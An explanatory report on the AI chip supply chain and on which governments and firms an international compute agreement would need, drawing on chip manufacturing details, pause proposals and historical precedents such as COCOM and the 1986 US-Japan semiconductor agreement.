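# Who would have to agree on global chip supply, and whether an agreement could last thirty years

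## Chip supply, compute policy and the parties an agreement would need

Companies train and run large AI systems on AI chips, a class of processor that includes the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American firm Nvidia. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. It is commonly measured by the number of chips or by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. One measure can be converted into the other using the chips' speed and running time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

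Compute policy is the part of AI policy that acts through the supply and use of these chips. A government may pay for more of them or restrict who can buy them. It may also set a compute threshold, a limit in FLOP or in chips above which a developer must report its work, accept supervision or stop. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments target chips before the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can then recall it. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can disconnect a user, inspectors can count them, and large numbers of them need a building with conspicuous power and cooling. Few firms can make them.

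No country contains the whole chip production chain, so an ambitious compute policy usually needs the consent of other parties. Which parties those are depends on how chips are made and what the policy is for.

### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia is a fabless firm, meaning that it designs chips but has other firms make them in factories called fabs. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out a circuit of billions of transistors, then send the layout to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) lists two foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung.

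The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Wafer makers melt silica sand, cast it as a cylinder and slice it, according to *The building blocks of technology* by ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits. Other machines then build the circuit on the wafer, one layer at a time. Deposition lays down a thin film, a light-sensitive coating called resist covers it, lithography prints the pattern, etching cuts the pattern into the film, ionization changes how well chosen areas of silicon conduct, and packaging comes last (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and getting from design to mass production takes hundreds of steps and up to four months.

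Lithography sets the limit on how small the circuit can be. The machine is a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, its optics shrink the image onto the coated wafer, and it then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* sets out. The smallest feature it can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

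Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. Shorter wavelengths therefore print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* describes EUV technology as unique to the company. A leading fab needs both kinds of machine, EUV for the most critical layers and DUV for the coarser ones. Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, though Sastry and colleagues note that this would be significantly less efficient.

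Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and has a name in nanometres, such as 7nm or 2nm. The number was once the size of a real feature on the chip but is now only a label, although a smaller number still means a more advanced process. When the wafer is complete, the manufacturer cuts it into dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit. The yield is the share of dies that work. Two fabs with the same machines can produce very different numbers of usable chips because their yields differ.

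An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a processor die, because ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking several memory dies into a block, which sits right beside the processor. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Nvidia relies on TSMC's method, CoWoS, which mounts the dies side by side on a shared base with fine wiring. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats memory capacity, yield and packaging as no less important than the processor die. A shortage of memory or packaging can stop shipments even when good processor dies are plentiful.

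Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing. A cloud company or AI developer then installs the chips in a data centre, often tens of thousands together, linked by fast networking. Developers use the chips to train new models and to run finished models for users (inference).

### Securing supply, denying it, and sharing a ceiling

Governments can mean different things by coordinating on chips. Partners may want to keep chips reaching all of them through an earthquake, a shortage or a blockade. They may want to deny chips to a rival so that its AI industry or armed forces fall behind. Or rivals may want a limit on compute that binds them all, because each fears what the others would do without one, or what the technology itself might lead to.

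Which countries would have to sign an agreement on AI chips depends on its purpose. In an agreement to secure supply, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would promise to keep chips moving among themselves, with processors coming from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China could stay outside if the partners had some way to get the refined minerals that now come mostly from China. In an agreement to deny supply, the same governments would promise to keep chips from Chinese buyers, and China would not need to sign. In an agreement on a ceiling, each signatory would limit how many chips it gathers in one place or what it does with them. This agreement would need China, because the limit would otherwise restrict only the other countries that accepted it.

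Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for that last case. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover how fast a follower could match the leading AI models, not how fast it could build a chip industry. Scher's group also concedes that nobody knows how far today's leading models are from the systems it fears. Even if both figures are wrong by a factor of two, an American ceiling without China would be short-lived. The draft therefore gives the two countries the first seats on its governing council, as explained in the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group behind the draft.

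The aims can also conflict. Denying chips to China gives it more reason to build its own supply chain, and a supply chain outside everyone else's reach makes a later ceiling harder to check. The size of this effect is disputed. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that export controls hasten Chinese independence, and the reply that China was working towards independence before the controls.

### A test for a necessary party

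A firm or government is a necessary party if the others could not achieve the agreement's aim without it. For an agreement to restrict access to AI chips, this depends on whether a party that refused to join, or its customers, could still obtain enough chips to defeat the aim, and how soon. For an agreement to secure supply, it depends on whether the partners could find enough chips elsewhere if that party refused, and how long they would have to wait.

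The value of what a party sells is a poor guide to the answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, separates two ways in which a supplier can hurt its customers. One is price. If C is the cost of making a product, p the price of one input and θ that input's share of the cost, then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 0.1 percent. An input can also matter through its quantity. If it disappears and nothing can replace it, the fab cannot make the chip at any price, which makes the input's supplier necessary. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from one country.

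By this test, an agreement to deny AI chips to China would need ASML but not a company that assembles servers. If the assembler refused to join, the firms that make its processors and memory could stop supplying it and send their parts to its competitors, so its refusal would change little. If ASML refused and sold EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers, they would need years to install the machines and raise their yield, but they could then print advanced chips in quantity, and the denial would have failed.

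"How soon" also depends on whether chips or chipmaking machines leak. An AI chip typically has a working life of only a few years, so smuggled chips give a quick advantage that fades. Chipmaking machines add to supply for many years. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that joins an agreement, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraws, so their draft restricts sales of machines more tightly than sales of chips.

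"Enough" is harder to define because the amount changes. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. Five years of that would reduce the requirement by a factor of 243 (3⁵). The trend may not continue, and their draft would restrict research to slow it. But a supplier too small to matter when an agreement begins could later supply enough chips to break it without increasing its annual output.

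### Why firms and governments both count

Much of what an agreement would need to control is know-how held inside firms. ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and its support engineers work inside its customers' fabs. Seizing such a fab would give a government the equipment, but not the people who keep it running or the next delivery of parts.

Governments can license or forbid chip sales and subsidise factories that no investor would pay for. They can also seize property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could move privately owned chips into monitored sites under its constitutional power to take property for public use, if it paid compensation. A government can also shield a firm from other governments' rules. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities cannot break up the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain because these are under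 foreign or state control, which leaves other governments with export controls and slowly building capacity at home.

In early 2026, either the US or the Chinese government could stop Nvidia from selling data-centre chips in China, even to willing buyers. In February the United States licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to particular customers in China. When Nvidia filed its annual report, it had earned nothing under the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in. It said it was effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market because it had no competitive product that both governments would approve. Nvidia has an interest in presenting export controls as harmful, but its account of needing both approvals does not depend on that.

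Location also complicates the count of necessary parties. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but Nvidia has begun production with it in Arizona, where American law applies to the fab. An agreement that needs a firm therefore tends to need at least one government as well, and sometimes two, because a government could order the firm to break its promises.

### Why thirty years

Some of the agreements under discussion would have to last for decades. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant field. The ban would have no fixed end date. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it would stand until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*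 (2025) describes a moratorium of "years or decades". Scher and colleagues also speak of decades because, they argue, nobody knows how long it will take to make such systems safe. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could run much longer in case five years is too short.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a shorter plan. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Even a five-year pause would strain the agreement, because compute keeps growing while both sides comply. A country that secretly resumed work late in the pause would need less time to overtake the frozen frontier than one that cheated at the start.

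One objection to the longest halts is that political conditions could change too much over thirty years. The balance of power could shift unpredictably, a signatory could withdraw at the worst moment, and more countries could become able to build advanced AI. On this view, it is better to settle matters early, while few parties have to agree. The objection also applies to the other aims, because a supplier that partners depend on today, or a denial that works today, may matter little in 2056.

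A thirty-year term also changes which countries pass the test for a necessary party. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. An agreement that runs to 2056 leaves time to do that more than once, so a country with no advanced fab in 2026 can be a necessary party even if it would be irrelevant to a five-year ceiling.

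## The first chip agreements, 1949 to 1996

Governments were negotiating over chips long before chips were used for AI. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept advanced technology, including chips and chipmaking machines, from the Soviet bloc. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on minimum prices for memory chips and, in a secret letter, on a share of Japan's market for foreign firms. In 1996 that agreement was replaced by an industry council, which still meets and in which both Taiwanese and Chinese chipmakers take part.

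### COCOM and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, was an agreement to deny supply. The Western allies did not expect to match the Warsaw Pact in troops or conventional weapons, so they relied on better technology, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains. That strategy depended on keeping that technology from the Warsaw Pact, including much that also had civilian uses.

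The IT Law Wiki names seventeen participants: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and twelve European countries. South Korea and Taiwan were not members. The members kept three lists of controlled goods, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial products. The industrial list included computers and chipmaking equipment. Members revised the lists periodically and met in Paris to rule on individual sales. If a company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, for example, its government had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale.

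According to a CIA paper from the time of the 1982–83 list review, every COCOM decision needed unanimity, and none bound the members under international law. The unanimity rule made exceptions hard to get, but it also let a single government keep a new item off the lists. Each member enforced the controls through its own export licensing. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reported that most members' national laws did not mention COCOM. According to the CIA paper, the controls had loosened by the early 1980s because Soviet industry had learned to make some of the listed goods, many member governments wanted the trade that détente had opened, and countries outside COCOM had begun to sell many of the same items.

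The best-known breach involved companies from two member countries. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines a few years earlier. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the controls. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. COCOM's rules barred the sale, and Toshiba Machine had got its Japanese export licence by describing a simpler model.

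Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and federal contracts with its parent company for three years. Japan prosecuted the subsidiary and raised the penalties in its export law. How much the sale helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its newer submarines were becoming quieter before the machines arrived. COCOM had no means of punishing either firm, but the United States could punish Toshiba because the company needed American customers.

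Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) reports a 1985 CIA study which found that Soviet factories were copying Intel and Motorola processors about five years after the originals. COCOM does not explain all of that lag, because Soviet planners had chosen to copy finished chips, and an industry that does so will always be behind. The copying also shows that sample chips got through the controls, but the Soviet Union could not turn them into an industry that kept pace.

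In May 1990 the United States had already proposed changes to COCOM's lists and administration, and the National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* warned that COCOM's credibility depended on its members responding to new political and economic realities. The members dissolved it on 31 March 1994, little more than two years after the Soviet Union ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a wider membership and aims at weapons proliferation rather than at one bloc, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. COCOM had lasted forty-five years, a long time for a body with no binding rules. For most of that time its members shared an adversary, and they lost their reason for restricting exports when that adversary disappeared.

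### Price floors and a secret letter

The United States and Japan were allies, and their dispute in the 1980s was commercial. American chipmakers were losing the market for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of a computer. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) reports that the American share of world DRAM sales fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. One maker's DRAM is almost interchangeable with another's, so when demand fell in 1985, producers could compete on little except price.

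American companies accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad at less than fair value, and the US Commerce Department then opened its own case. In its preliminary findings, fair value exceeded the Japanese firms' export prices for newer DRAMs by 20 to 109 percent. Irwin doubts that the exporters were selling at a loss. The department had compared their prices with its own estimate of what the chips should have cost in Japan. In the case on an older generation of DRAM, the one Japanese firm that supplied verifiable figures had made more than the 8 percent profit that American law took as a minimum. But punitive duties would follow more or less automatically, so Japan had a strong reason to settle.

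The two governments signed the semiconductor *Arrangement* (GATT, 1986) on 2 September 1986. Under it, Japanese exporters would report their costs and prices, product by product, to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). If Washington believed a firm was selling too cheaply in the United States, it could demand consultations, which had to finish within fourteen days unless both sides agreed to extend them. Japan would then act to stop the sales. Under a linked agreement with the exporters, the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each firm every quarter, based on that firm's costs. This second agreement covered DRAM and EPROM, a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

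The text was much weaker on sales to the rest of the world, where Japan promised only to "monitor, as appropriate" its firms' prices. American chipmakers cared about those sales because a price floor in the United States alone would have made chips more expensive there than elsewhere.

The second half of the bargain concerned Japan's own market. The published text referred to gradual and steady improvement for foreign sellers. In a secret side letter, which Irwin reprints, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign-owned companies would reach slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said that this "can be realized". The American trade negotiators withheld the letter even from other US agencies. Japan could therefore deny having promised anything, and Washington, which insisted that it had, could not show the text in public.

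### How Japan enforced it

MITI had no legal power to order firms to raise prices. It could use published demand forecasts to tell each company how much to produce, and it could let export licences stall for companies that ignored them. Many ignored them at first. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly among the least cooperative. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. By one account, a car boot held about 25,000 chips, enough to save the buyer more than $40,000 when the price gap was $2 a chip.

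In February 1987 MITI told producers to cut output by 10 percent. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, which had pressed for the agreement, accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who had pushed for the dumping case, thought MITI had little choice, because a government that must keep prices up has to restrain supply. The two countries had in effect agreed on a ceiling for Japanese chip exports.

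American officials lost patience within seven months. The CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese chipmaker Oki into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed the tariffs on $135 million of these goods to cheap sales in third countries, and those on the other $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's market. The tariffs covered products made by the main chipmakers, including NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, and after that the firms followed MITI's instructions more closely. By November the administration had lifted the tariffs it had imposed over third-country sales.

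Other governments objected to the part of the agreement that affected them. The European Community complained to GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, that the United States and Japan had no right to raise chip prices in Europe. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries broke the treaty, and Japan said it would stop. A year later the Community signed its own minimum-price agreement with Japan.

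### What buyers paid, and what the sellers gained

The first price floors were based on old production data, and the American price of a 256K DRAM almost doubled within weeks. Better data brought it down again. The price later rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, at a stage in the chip's life when memory prices normally fall. This rise came partly from a boom in computer sales and partly from MITI's production cuts, which had also held back investment in new capacity.

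Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, faults the design of the price floor. A chipmaker's costs fall as it gains experience with a product, so a firm may sensibly sell early output below its current cost. A floor that doesn't account for this keeps prices above what competition would produce. Japanese firms made about 90 percent of the memory chips in question, so they collected most of the extra profit. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers also got cheaper chips than their foreign rivals.

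Irwin cites rough estimates by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott that fit this account. Chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million. By these estimates, the agreement cost buyers more than four dollars for every dollar gained by the American producers it was meant to help. It also didn't bring American firms back into DRAM. Seven of them planned a joint memory company, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 when firms such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips. The main American winners were Texas Instruments and Micron, the two merchant producers that had never left the business. Micron, then a small company in Idaho, increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

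The market-share target has a better record.

| Date | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986, before the agreement | 8.5% |
| First quarter of 1987, before the tariffs | 9.0% |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% |
| 1996 | 30.6% |

The figures to 1992 are Irwin's, and the last comes from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1996). Defenders of the agreement point to the number in the side letter. Prestowitz complained that American negotiators would ask for access, hear that they already had it, and then have no answer when Japan asked how much more they wanted. In 1983 Japan had promised to encourage purchases of American chips, in language much like the published text of 1986, but that promise included no target that anyone could check. When the agreement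 expired, Clinton said in his *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement* (1996) that the American industry had regained its position as world leader.

Some analysts instead credited a cheaper dollar, better American chips and rising demand for American microprocessors, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. Irwin, a critic of the agreement, finds little support for the microprocessor explanation in detailed sales data, at least up to 1992. He gives some weight to MITI, which surveyed Japanese companies on their purchasing plans and pressed them to buy abroad. That seems a fair reading of the climb to 20 percent, but it explains much less of the next ten points, which no government had asked for. American firms regained world leadership largely in microprocessors, which the price floors did not cover.

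### Renewal and expiry

Chip buyers organised too late to stop the first agreement, but they helped change the second. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby for computer makers. It wanted the agreement scrapped, or at least the price floors removed. The US trade representative told the computer makers to settle the matter with the chipmakers, and the two industries produced a joint position. The renewal of June 1991 accordingly dropped the floors. It also moved the 20 percent figure into the public text, with a sentence describing it as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In return, Washington lifted the last $165 million of tariffs.

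By 1996 Japan was refusing to renew the agreement again. European Voice (1996) reported that the European Union, left out of the bilateral deals for a decade, encouraged the refusal. Washington also had less leverage. Analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Japan Reach Accord on a New Semiconductor Trade Agreement* (1996) said the new World Trade Organization had ruled out the kind of unilateral sanctions that Reagan used in 1987. The agreement expired on 31 July. Two days later, after a 33-hour session in Vancouver, the two governments replaced it with a promise to review market trends. The two countries' industry associations took over collecting market data and set up a council.

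### The World Semiconductor Council

At first the council was open only to industries whose governments had abolished tariffs on chips, which left out Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Its six members are now the industry associations of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe, China and Taiwan. Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei, a name that lets its industry participate alongside China's. At the June 2026 meeting in Geneva, a TSMC executive led the Taiwanese delegation, the head of the American chip designer AMD led the American one, and a Samsung executive led the Korean one (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). A year earlier, the head of the Chinese memory maker Yangtze Memory chaired the meeting in Qingdao (World Semiconductor Council, *WSC Joint Statement*, 2025).

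The companies cannot bargain over prices or output, and antitrust lawyers attend the whole meeting. The companies agree on a joint statement with recommendations, which each association takes to its own government. The governments then discuss it each autumn at the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission founded GAMS in June 1999, and Taiwan and then China joined later, according to USTR's *Semiconductors*. Attendance is voluntary. The GAMS *Chairman's Summary* (2015) does not list China among the delegations, although China had hosted the industry council that year.

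This arrangement works best when every member wants the same thing, and even then it works slowly. The World Semiconductor Council's *WSC 2012 Joint Statement* (2012) asked governments to end import duties on one new class of chip from January 2013. The governments were still discussing that class in October 2015, and the duties fell only under a wider World Trade Organization deal that December. The members have also agreed to limit emissions of perfluorinated compounds, potent greenhouse gases that fabs use. Their reduction rate was 82.6 percent in 2022, and their voluntary goal is 85 percent by 2030.

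Subsidies have been harder. The industry and the governments reviewed 42 national support programmes in two rounds and took up twelve more in 2023. They discussed those twelve at workshops in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025 but planned no workshop for 2026, and the council's statement refers to differences over what counts as a support programme. The statement does not name export controls, which divide the members most. Its closest reference to them is a remark that government policies sometimes worsen weaknesses in the supply chain. The governments do acknowledge in it that no single region could reproduce the whole chain. The council has kept every major chipmaking economy talking through three decades of disputes, largely by leaving them to governments.

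### Korean memory and the limits of a two-country deal

The 1986 price floors applied to two products, DRAM and EPROM chips, but only DRAM prices soared in 1988. Irwin attributes the difference to market share. Japanese firms dominated DRAM, so two governments could move the world price by pressing a few companies (the American dumping cases had named six). In EPROM, Intel and other American producers had stayed in business, so holding back Japanese output had much less effect on the price.

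Firms could also avoid the price floors by moving production to other countries. Motorola bought unpackaged DRAM dies from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia, and Japanese companies opened fabs in the United States. The agreement did not cover South Korean producers, so they sold at the higher world price without a required minimum or MITI limits on their output. Irwin finds that this hastened the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai into DRAM. Their sales in Japan could also count toward the market-share target, because the side letter included sales by any foreign-owned company.

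According to the encyclopaedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, South Korea's share of the DRAM market rose from 5 percent in 1987 to 40 percent in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75 percent to 20 percent. The article attributes this shift to the anti-dumping measures. But the price floors lasted only until 1991, so they can explain the Korean firms' early profits better than their gains over the following decade.

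The US government had a chance to bring the newcomers, South Korea's chipmakers, into an agreement. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against the three Korean firms, and the Commerce Department's preliminary estimate put fair value 87 percent above Samsung's prices. South Korea offered a deal modelled on Japan's, with monitored prices and measurable growth in American sales. Micron opposed the offer because it expected high duties, and the US government did not pursue it. The final figure for Samsung was 0.74 percent. By the time Irwin's study appeared, Samsung had passed Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Nvidia's three memory suppliers were all involved in the 1992 complaint. Micron filed it, and its targets included Samsung and Hyundai, whose chip business grew into SK Hynix.

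## How chip fabrication came to depend on a few firms, 1987 to 2018

In the 1970s and early 1980s a typical chip company designed its own chips and made them in its own fabs. Some of the biggest producers, such as IBM and AT&T, made chips only for their own equipment. By early 2018 several of the largest chip companies owned no fabs, only four manufacturers could make processors at the most advanced node, and only one company sold EUV machines.

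### Design and manufacture separate

*Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) describes TSMC as the world's first contract manufacturer of other companies' chips. Taiwan's government provided $100 million towards TSMC's first foundry in 1987, and Philips of the Netherlands was an early customer. Until then, a design company without a fab had to rent capacity from a chipmaker that might also be its competitor. TSMC had no chips of its own to sell, so it did not compete with its customers.

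The model spread as manufacturing became more uniform. Many products that had once needed a special process could now use CMOS, the most common one, and by the late 1990s the foundries' CMOS processes rivalled those of the best integrated producers. Trade rules also helped. Bown and Wang point to the 1995 international agreement on intellectual property, which made designers less afraid that a foundry would leak their work to other clients. A 1997 agreement then eliminated tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment in the main economies. Chips are light and valuable, so shipping them between continents adds little to their cost.

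In 2002, the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* described a large number of specialist design firms entering the industry. While their numbers grew, manufacturing became concentrated in fewer places. A new company no longer needed the money for a fab, and the combined orders of many small companies could fill a fab that none of them could have filled alone. Fabless firms now make up about 90 percent of chip companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026).

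### The cost of a fab, and who can fill it

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) gives a frequently quoted estimate that the cost of a leading fab had risen by 11 percent a year for 25 years, according to DV Hardware's summary, *Is the era of general purpose computing over?* At that rate, the cost doubles about every six and a half years.

| Date | Cost of a leading fab |
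|---|---|
| 1992 | about $0.5 billion (worked back from the 2017 figure at 11% a year) |
| 2017 | about $7 billion (Semiconductor Industry Association, cited by DV Hardware) |
| Early 2020s | more than $20 billion, with equipment (Bown and Wang) |

These figures may not describe fabs of the same size, and the 2017 estimate may leave out some of the equipment. The rise after 2017 is much steeper than 11 percent a year. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction than of the exact pace. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, written when four companies remained at the leading edge, put the cost of a fab above $10 billion.

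A high fixed cost favours the company that can fill its fab with orders. Suppose two companies, A and B, each build a fab for $20 billion and write the cost off evenly over five years. Each then records a cost of $4 billion a year, even if its fab is idle. A has orders for 100,000 wafers a month and B for 50,000. Materials, power and wages cost each company $4,000 a wafer. Each wafer holds 60 large dies. A has had more practice, so 80 percent of its dies work, compared with 60 percent of B's.

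| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Fab cost per wafer | $3,333 | $6,667 |
| Other costs per wafer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total per wafer | $7,333 | $10,667 |
| Working dies per wafer | 48 | 36 |
| Cost per working die | $153 | $296 |

At any price between $153 and $296 a die, A makes a profit and B makes a loss. A can put its profit towards the next fab, which will cost more, while B has none to invest. A smaller fab would have cost B less to build, but developing a new process costs about as much for a small output as for a large one. Only the price of the fab in this example is an industry figure, and the other numbers are assumptions. A smaller gap between the two firms in orders or yield would give A a smaller lead.

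The difference in yield stands for learning by doing. Engineers find the causes of faulty dies by making wafers, so the company that has made the most usually has the best yield. Bown and Wang cite a study of DRAM by Irwin and Klenow, covering 1974 to 1992, in which unit cost fell by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled:

unit cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

On that curve, a company with four times its rival's cumulative output has doubled its output two more times, and its unit cost is 36 percent lower (0.8² = 0.64).

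Goldberg and colleagues find a similar rate, around 22 percent, in a model built on industry data for 2004 to 2019. They also find that experience at one node helps a foundry with its other nodes, which favours a company like TSMC that runs many at once. But some of the learning crosses borders and reaches other firms, which Goldberg's group suspects happens through customers and equipment suppliers who work with several foundries. That should help followers catch up, so learning alone cannot explain why so many dropped out. Followers also had to pay for a fab and find customers.

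### Why customers rarely move

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that engineers design a chip for one particular process, using a kit of rules and data that the fab supplies. Another foundry's process has different rules, so switching foundries means redoing and retesting much of the design. Chip companies therefore commit to a foundry long before they have anything to sell.

Customers also choose a foundry on its promise to deliver future nodes. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that customers expect each new node on schedule, and that a manufacturer that falls one node behind can lose them for years. Losing customers then raises the manufacturer's costs, because it has fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of its next fab and less production experience to help it raise its yield. A late node can therefore do lasting damage even if the company solves the technical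 problem a year or two later.

### State support in Taiwan and South Korea

The state, rather than private investors, carried the early risk in both countries. In the mid-1970s Taiwan's government set up a public research organisation, which built a pilot plant with help from the American company RCA. The organisation gradually moved towards the most advanced chipmaking technology and passed what it learned to private industry through licences and spin-off companies, including TSMC and UMC, now another large foundry. The government also offered cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land.

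South Korea already had large conglomerates, so its government worked through them. The government named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per head was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. According to Goldberg and colleagues, it paid for the vast majority of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s, while Samsung and Hyundai received subsidised credit. American companies also supplied technology. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai had twenty-two technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. Micron licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s and later accused it of dumping.

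China used many of the same policies from the 1980s onwards without reaching the frontier. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they note that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had better access to it than China because they were American allies. They also cite an argument that China's home market was too small until the 2010s for its government to demand technology in exchange for sales. The comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways, but it suggests that subsidies alone were not enough.

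Subsidies may have mattered more for where later fabs went. In 2020 the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a fab cost 30 percent more to operate in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40 to 70 percent of the difference to foreign subsidies. The association was campaigning for American subsidies at the time, so its estimate may be too high. Customers also drew fabs to Asia. By 2020, 62 percent of the chips sold to electronics makers went to Asia, where contract manufacturers assembled most of the world's phones and computers.

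### From twenty-five manufacturers to three

DV Hardware, again following Thompson and Spanuth, counts 25 manufacturers at the leading edge in 2002 and four when its article appeared: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up its 7nm process, which left three.

The usual count of three advanced processor makers includes Intel, which was still competing but was behind at the time. Bown and Wang find only two firms producing below 10nm, TSMC with 92 percent of output and Samsung with 8 percent. These figures cover only processors. Memory production concentrated separately, and by the early 2000s four companies dominated it: Micron, Samsung, Hynix and Infineon, a German company that had split from Siemens. That was few enough for a cartel, and in 2004 and 2005 three of them pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices. Some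 of their executives went to prison. Today Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all DRAM.

Observers disagreed about whether depending on so few firms was dangerous. Paolo Gargini, who had long led the industry's technology roadmap, said in Communications of the ACM that two leading suppliers were sufficient and three would be great. He was talking about technical progress, and may have been right about that. But having only two suppliers is less reassuring for supply, because an earthquake or a blockade that stopped one would leave buyers with only the other.

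National shares changed just as much. The table below groups the chip companies on Bown and Wang's top-ten revenue lists by where each company is based.

| Home of company | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Japan | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
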